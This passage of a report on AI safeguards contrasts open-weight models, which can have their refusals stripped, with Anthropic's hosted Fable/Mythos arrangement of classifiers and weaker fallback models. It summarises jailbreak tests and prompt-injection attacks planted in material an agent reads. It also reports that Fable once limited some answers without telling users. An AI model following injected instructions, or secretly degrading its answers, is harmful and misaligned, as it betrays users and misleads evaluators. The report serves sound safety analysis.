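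Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks, but left up others with similar descriptions and did not explain to Stokel-Walker why. The maker of the safeguard-removal program argues that an altered model simply answers questions, which does not make it a weapon. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, grants that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but considers distributing the altered models to everyone a different matter.

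This gap between what an expert can do and what anyone can download affects how a developer should interpret its tests. OpenAI called its fine-tuned gpt-oss a worst case. For refusals alone, the worst case is now close to the ordinary one, because a user no longer needs skill to find a model that doesn't refuse.

### The case for publishing weights

Thinking Machines argues that people should be able to shape the AI systems used in their jobs themselves, because they know best what those systems should do. Every model reflects its trainers' assumptions, which others can inspect and revise only if they have the weights. Without strong open models, a few companies would hold most of the expertise in training and running AI.

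Much of the evidence about how safeguards fail has also come from open-weight models. Outside researchers could discover that refusals depend on the first few words of a response, or on a simple internal signal, because they had direct access to the models. Defenders use open-weight models too. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, fine-tuned one to find and fix software flaws, and OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into safety classifiers.

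But a developer cannot take a release back. It cannot see what people do with the weights, cut off someone who misuses them or repair a safeguard in copies that others already hold. Thinking Machines acknowledges this and proposes widening access in stages, beginning with monitored use for a limited group. Hosted fine-tuning comes between ordinary access and open weights. Customers train the model on their own data, but the company keeps the weights on its computers and can monitor use and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this middle stage as well as a safety argument for it.

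Some of the benefits do not require full release. Vetted researchers could study a model's internals under an agreement, as Thinking Machines itself suggests. But a developer that chooses its own examiners can exclude critics, whereas anyone can examine public weights. Customisation and independence are even harder to provide through a company's servers.

Whether openness favours attackers or defenders in cybersecurity remains uncertain. A capable model can help organisations patch their systems before an attack, but it can also help attackers exploit many unpatched systems. The balance depends partly on how fast people install fixes, which no test of the model can measure.

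### One Claude model, two products

Anthropic can put safeguards around its model as well as inside it, because every request passes through computers that Anthropic or its partners control. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

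So Fable's weights also contain the knowledge behind anything Mythos can do and Fable cannot. The product masks that knowledge, and the company does not claim to have removed it.

The hidden ability appears to be considerable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a test from the 5.2 system card in which experts had 16 hours to work on a difficult task with Mythos's help. One version of the task concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without Mythos would have taken 15 working days, and 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage version said they could not have finished in time without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. These results are judgements by graders and participants, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised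 trial like the one by Hong and colleagues.

Anthropic introduced the arrangement in stages. In April 2026 it gave its first model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend or maintain important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months after it had judged that no existing safeguard was sufficient.

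The safeguards Anthropic described at that launch include refusal training and separate classifiers that check the conversation for harmful requests and harmful output. If a classifier detects a restricted subject, it stops Fable from answering, and a less capable Claude model replies instead. The user sees a notice that this has happened.

With this fallback, a harmless question caught by mistake still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The fallback protects against misuse only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or has adequate safeguards of its own.

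Anthropic relaxes restrictions for vetted users in the field they work in. At the June launch, it planned to give selected biologists access without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. Another product, Claude Security, uses Mythos to scan a company's code for flaws. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Claude Security's customers receive the findings but cannot give Mythos their own instructions.

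The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic worries that this would spread near-frontier abilities to models without its safeguards.

### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Legitimate and harmful requests overlap in subjects such as virology, so adjusting a classifier to catch more of the harmful ones also makes it catch more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate on harmless requests affects many people.

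Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones. About 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless, although it classifies about 98% of all requests correctly.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably benign, and calls this a safety margin. A user who finds a small gap in the classifier should then reach only these low-risk requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback to the weaker model, but the rate varied widely between fields. At launch, Fable passed almost all biology questions to the weaker model.

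In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork became much less likely to trigger the classifier. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered it, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

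Benchmarks give one measure of how Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards affect other work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened, and the blog paddo objects that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. paddo also reports that on two other benchmarks, Fable scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened.

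Access to Mythos helps only some of these users. In September, the life-sciences programme for version 5.1 accepted only organisations in the United States. By November, Anthropic had expanded its verification programmes for biology and cybersecurity, but a student, a hobbyist or a small laboratory may still find it hard to qualify. Every business customer also loses some privacy, because Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days to look for attacks that can't be detected from a single request.

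Users also may not know which model they are getting. Fable 5 originally limited some requests about developing frontier AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic made the limits visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". An unannounced limit can mislead both evaluators and customers, because they may mistake a restricted answer for the best the model can do.

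### How well the safeguards hold

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Most are narrow and unlock one kind of answer, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The table lists the main published attempts on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, as Anthropic and paddo report them.

| Testers | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside bug hunters, over 1,000 hours | Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak |
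| An outside partner, using single requests and 30 public techniques | Fable 5 | No harmful request answered |
| UK AI Security Institute, brief first test | Fable 5 | Progress toward a universal jailbreak |
| Amazon researchers | Fable 5 | Several software flaws found, and code exploiting one |
| Trajectory Labs, 74 hours and 6,500 requests | Fable 5.1 | No working exploit from Fable alone, four with the help of a second model |

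These results show that getting past the safeguards takes skill and time, but not that it is impossible. Anthropic says that full protection is probably impossible. The institute made progress within a short period, which suggests that a long search by experts would be a harder test than many hours of attempts by a mixed group. In another of Anthropic's launch tests, Fable made no progress on cyberattack tasks, but that test did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

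The Amazon result had the largest consequences. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, which would mean that the researchers had reached only into the safety margin.

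Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more coding requests that were harmless. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, government testers called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The fix took less than three weeks and applied to every user at once, which the publisher of an open model could not have done.

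Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model creates a different weakness. According to paddo, attackers in tests of Fable 5.1 tried to take over the model while it worked for a user, for example by planting instructions in material it would read. Against the stronger of two coding attackers, 64% of requests went to fallback models, and every successful attack came from a reply by one of them. None of the 2,826 replies from Fable itself led to a successful attack.

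This does not prove that Fable is that much more secure, because the classifier had already diverted the requests it rated most suspicious, so Fable may have received the easier ones. But users do receive the fallback replies, so the weakness affects them whichever model causes it. These attacks harm the user of the product, which is a separate danger from a user extracting knowledge about weapons. Anthropic's own assessment found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

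Outside checks of closed models depend on what the company allows. Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The 5.2 system card again has a section on the institute's tests, in its alignment chapter. Any laboratory can test an open-weight model without permission, but only after its release.

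All of Fable's classifiers also depend on the weights staying private, since a thief could run the model without them and would face only its trained refusals. Even without a theft, the protection may be temporary. The Irish Times notes that open models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading closed ones within six to twelve months. If that continues, restricting an ability in Claude gives defenders about that long to prepare before people can download an open model with a similar ability and remove its refusals.
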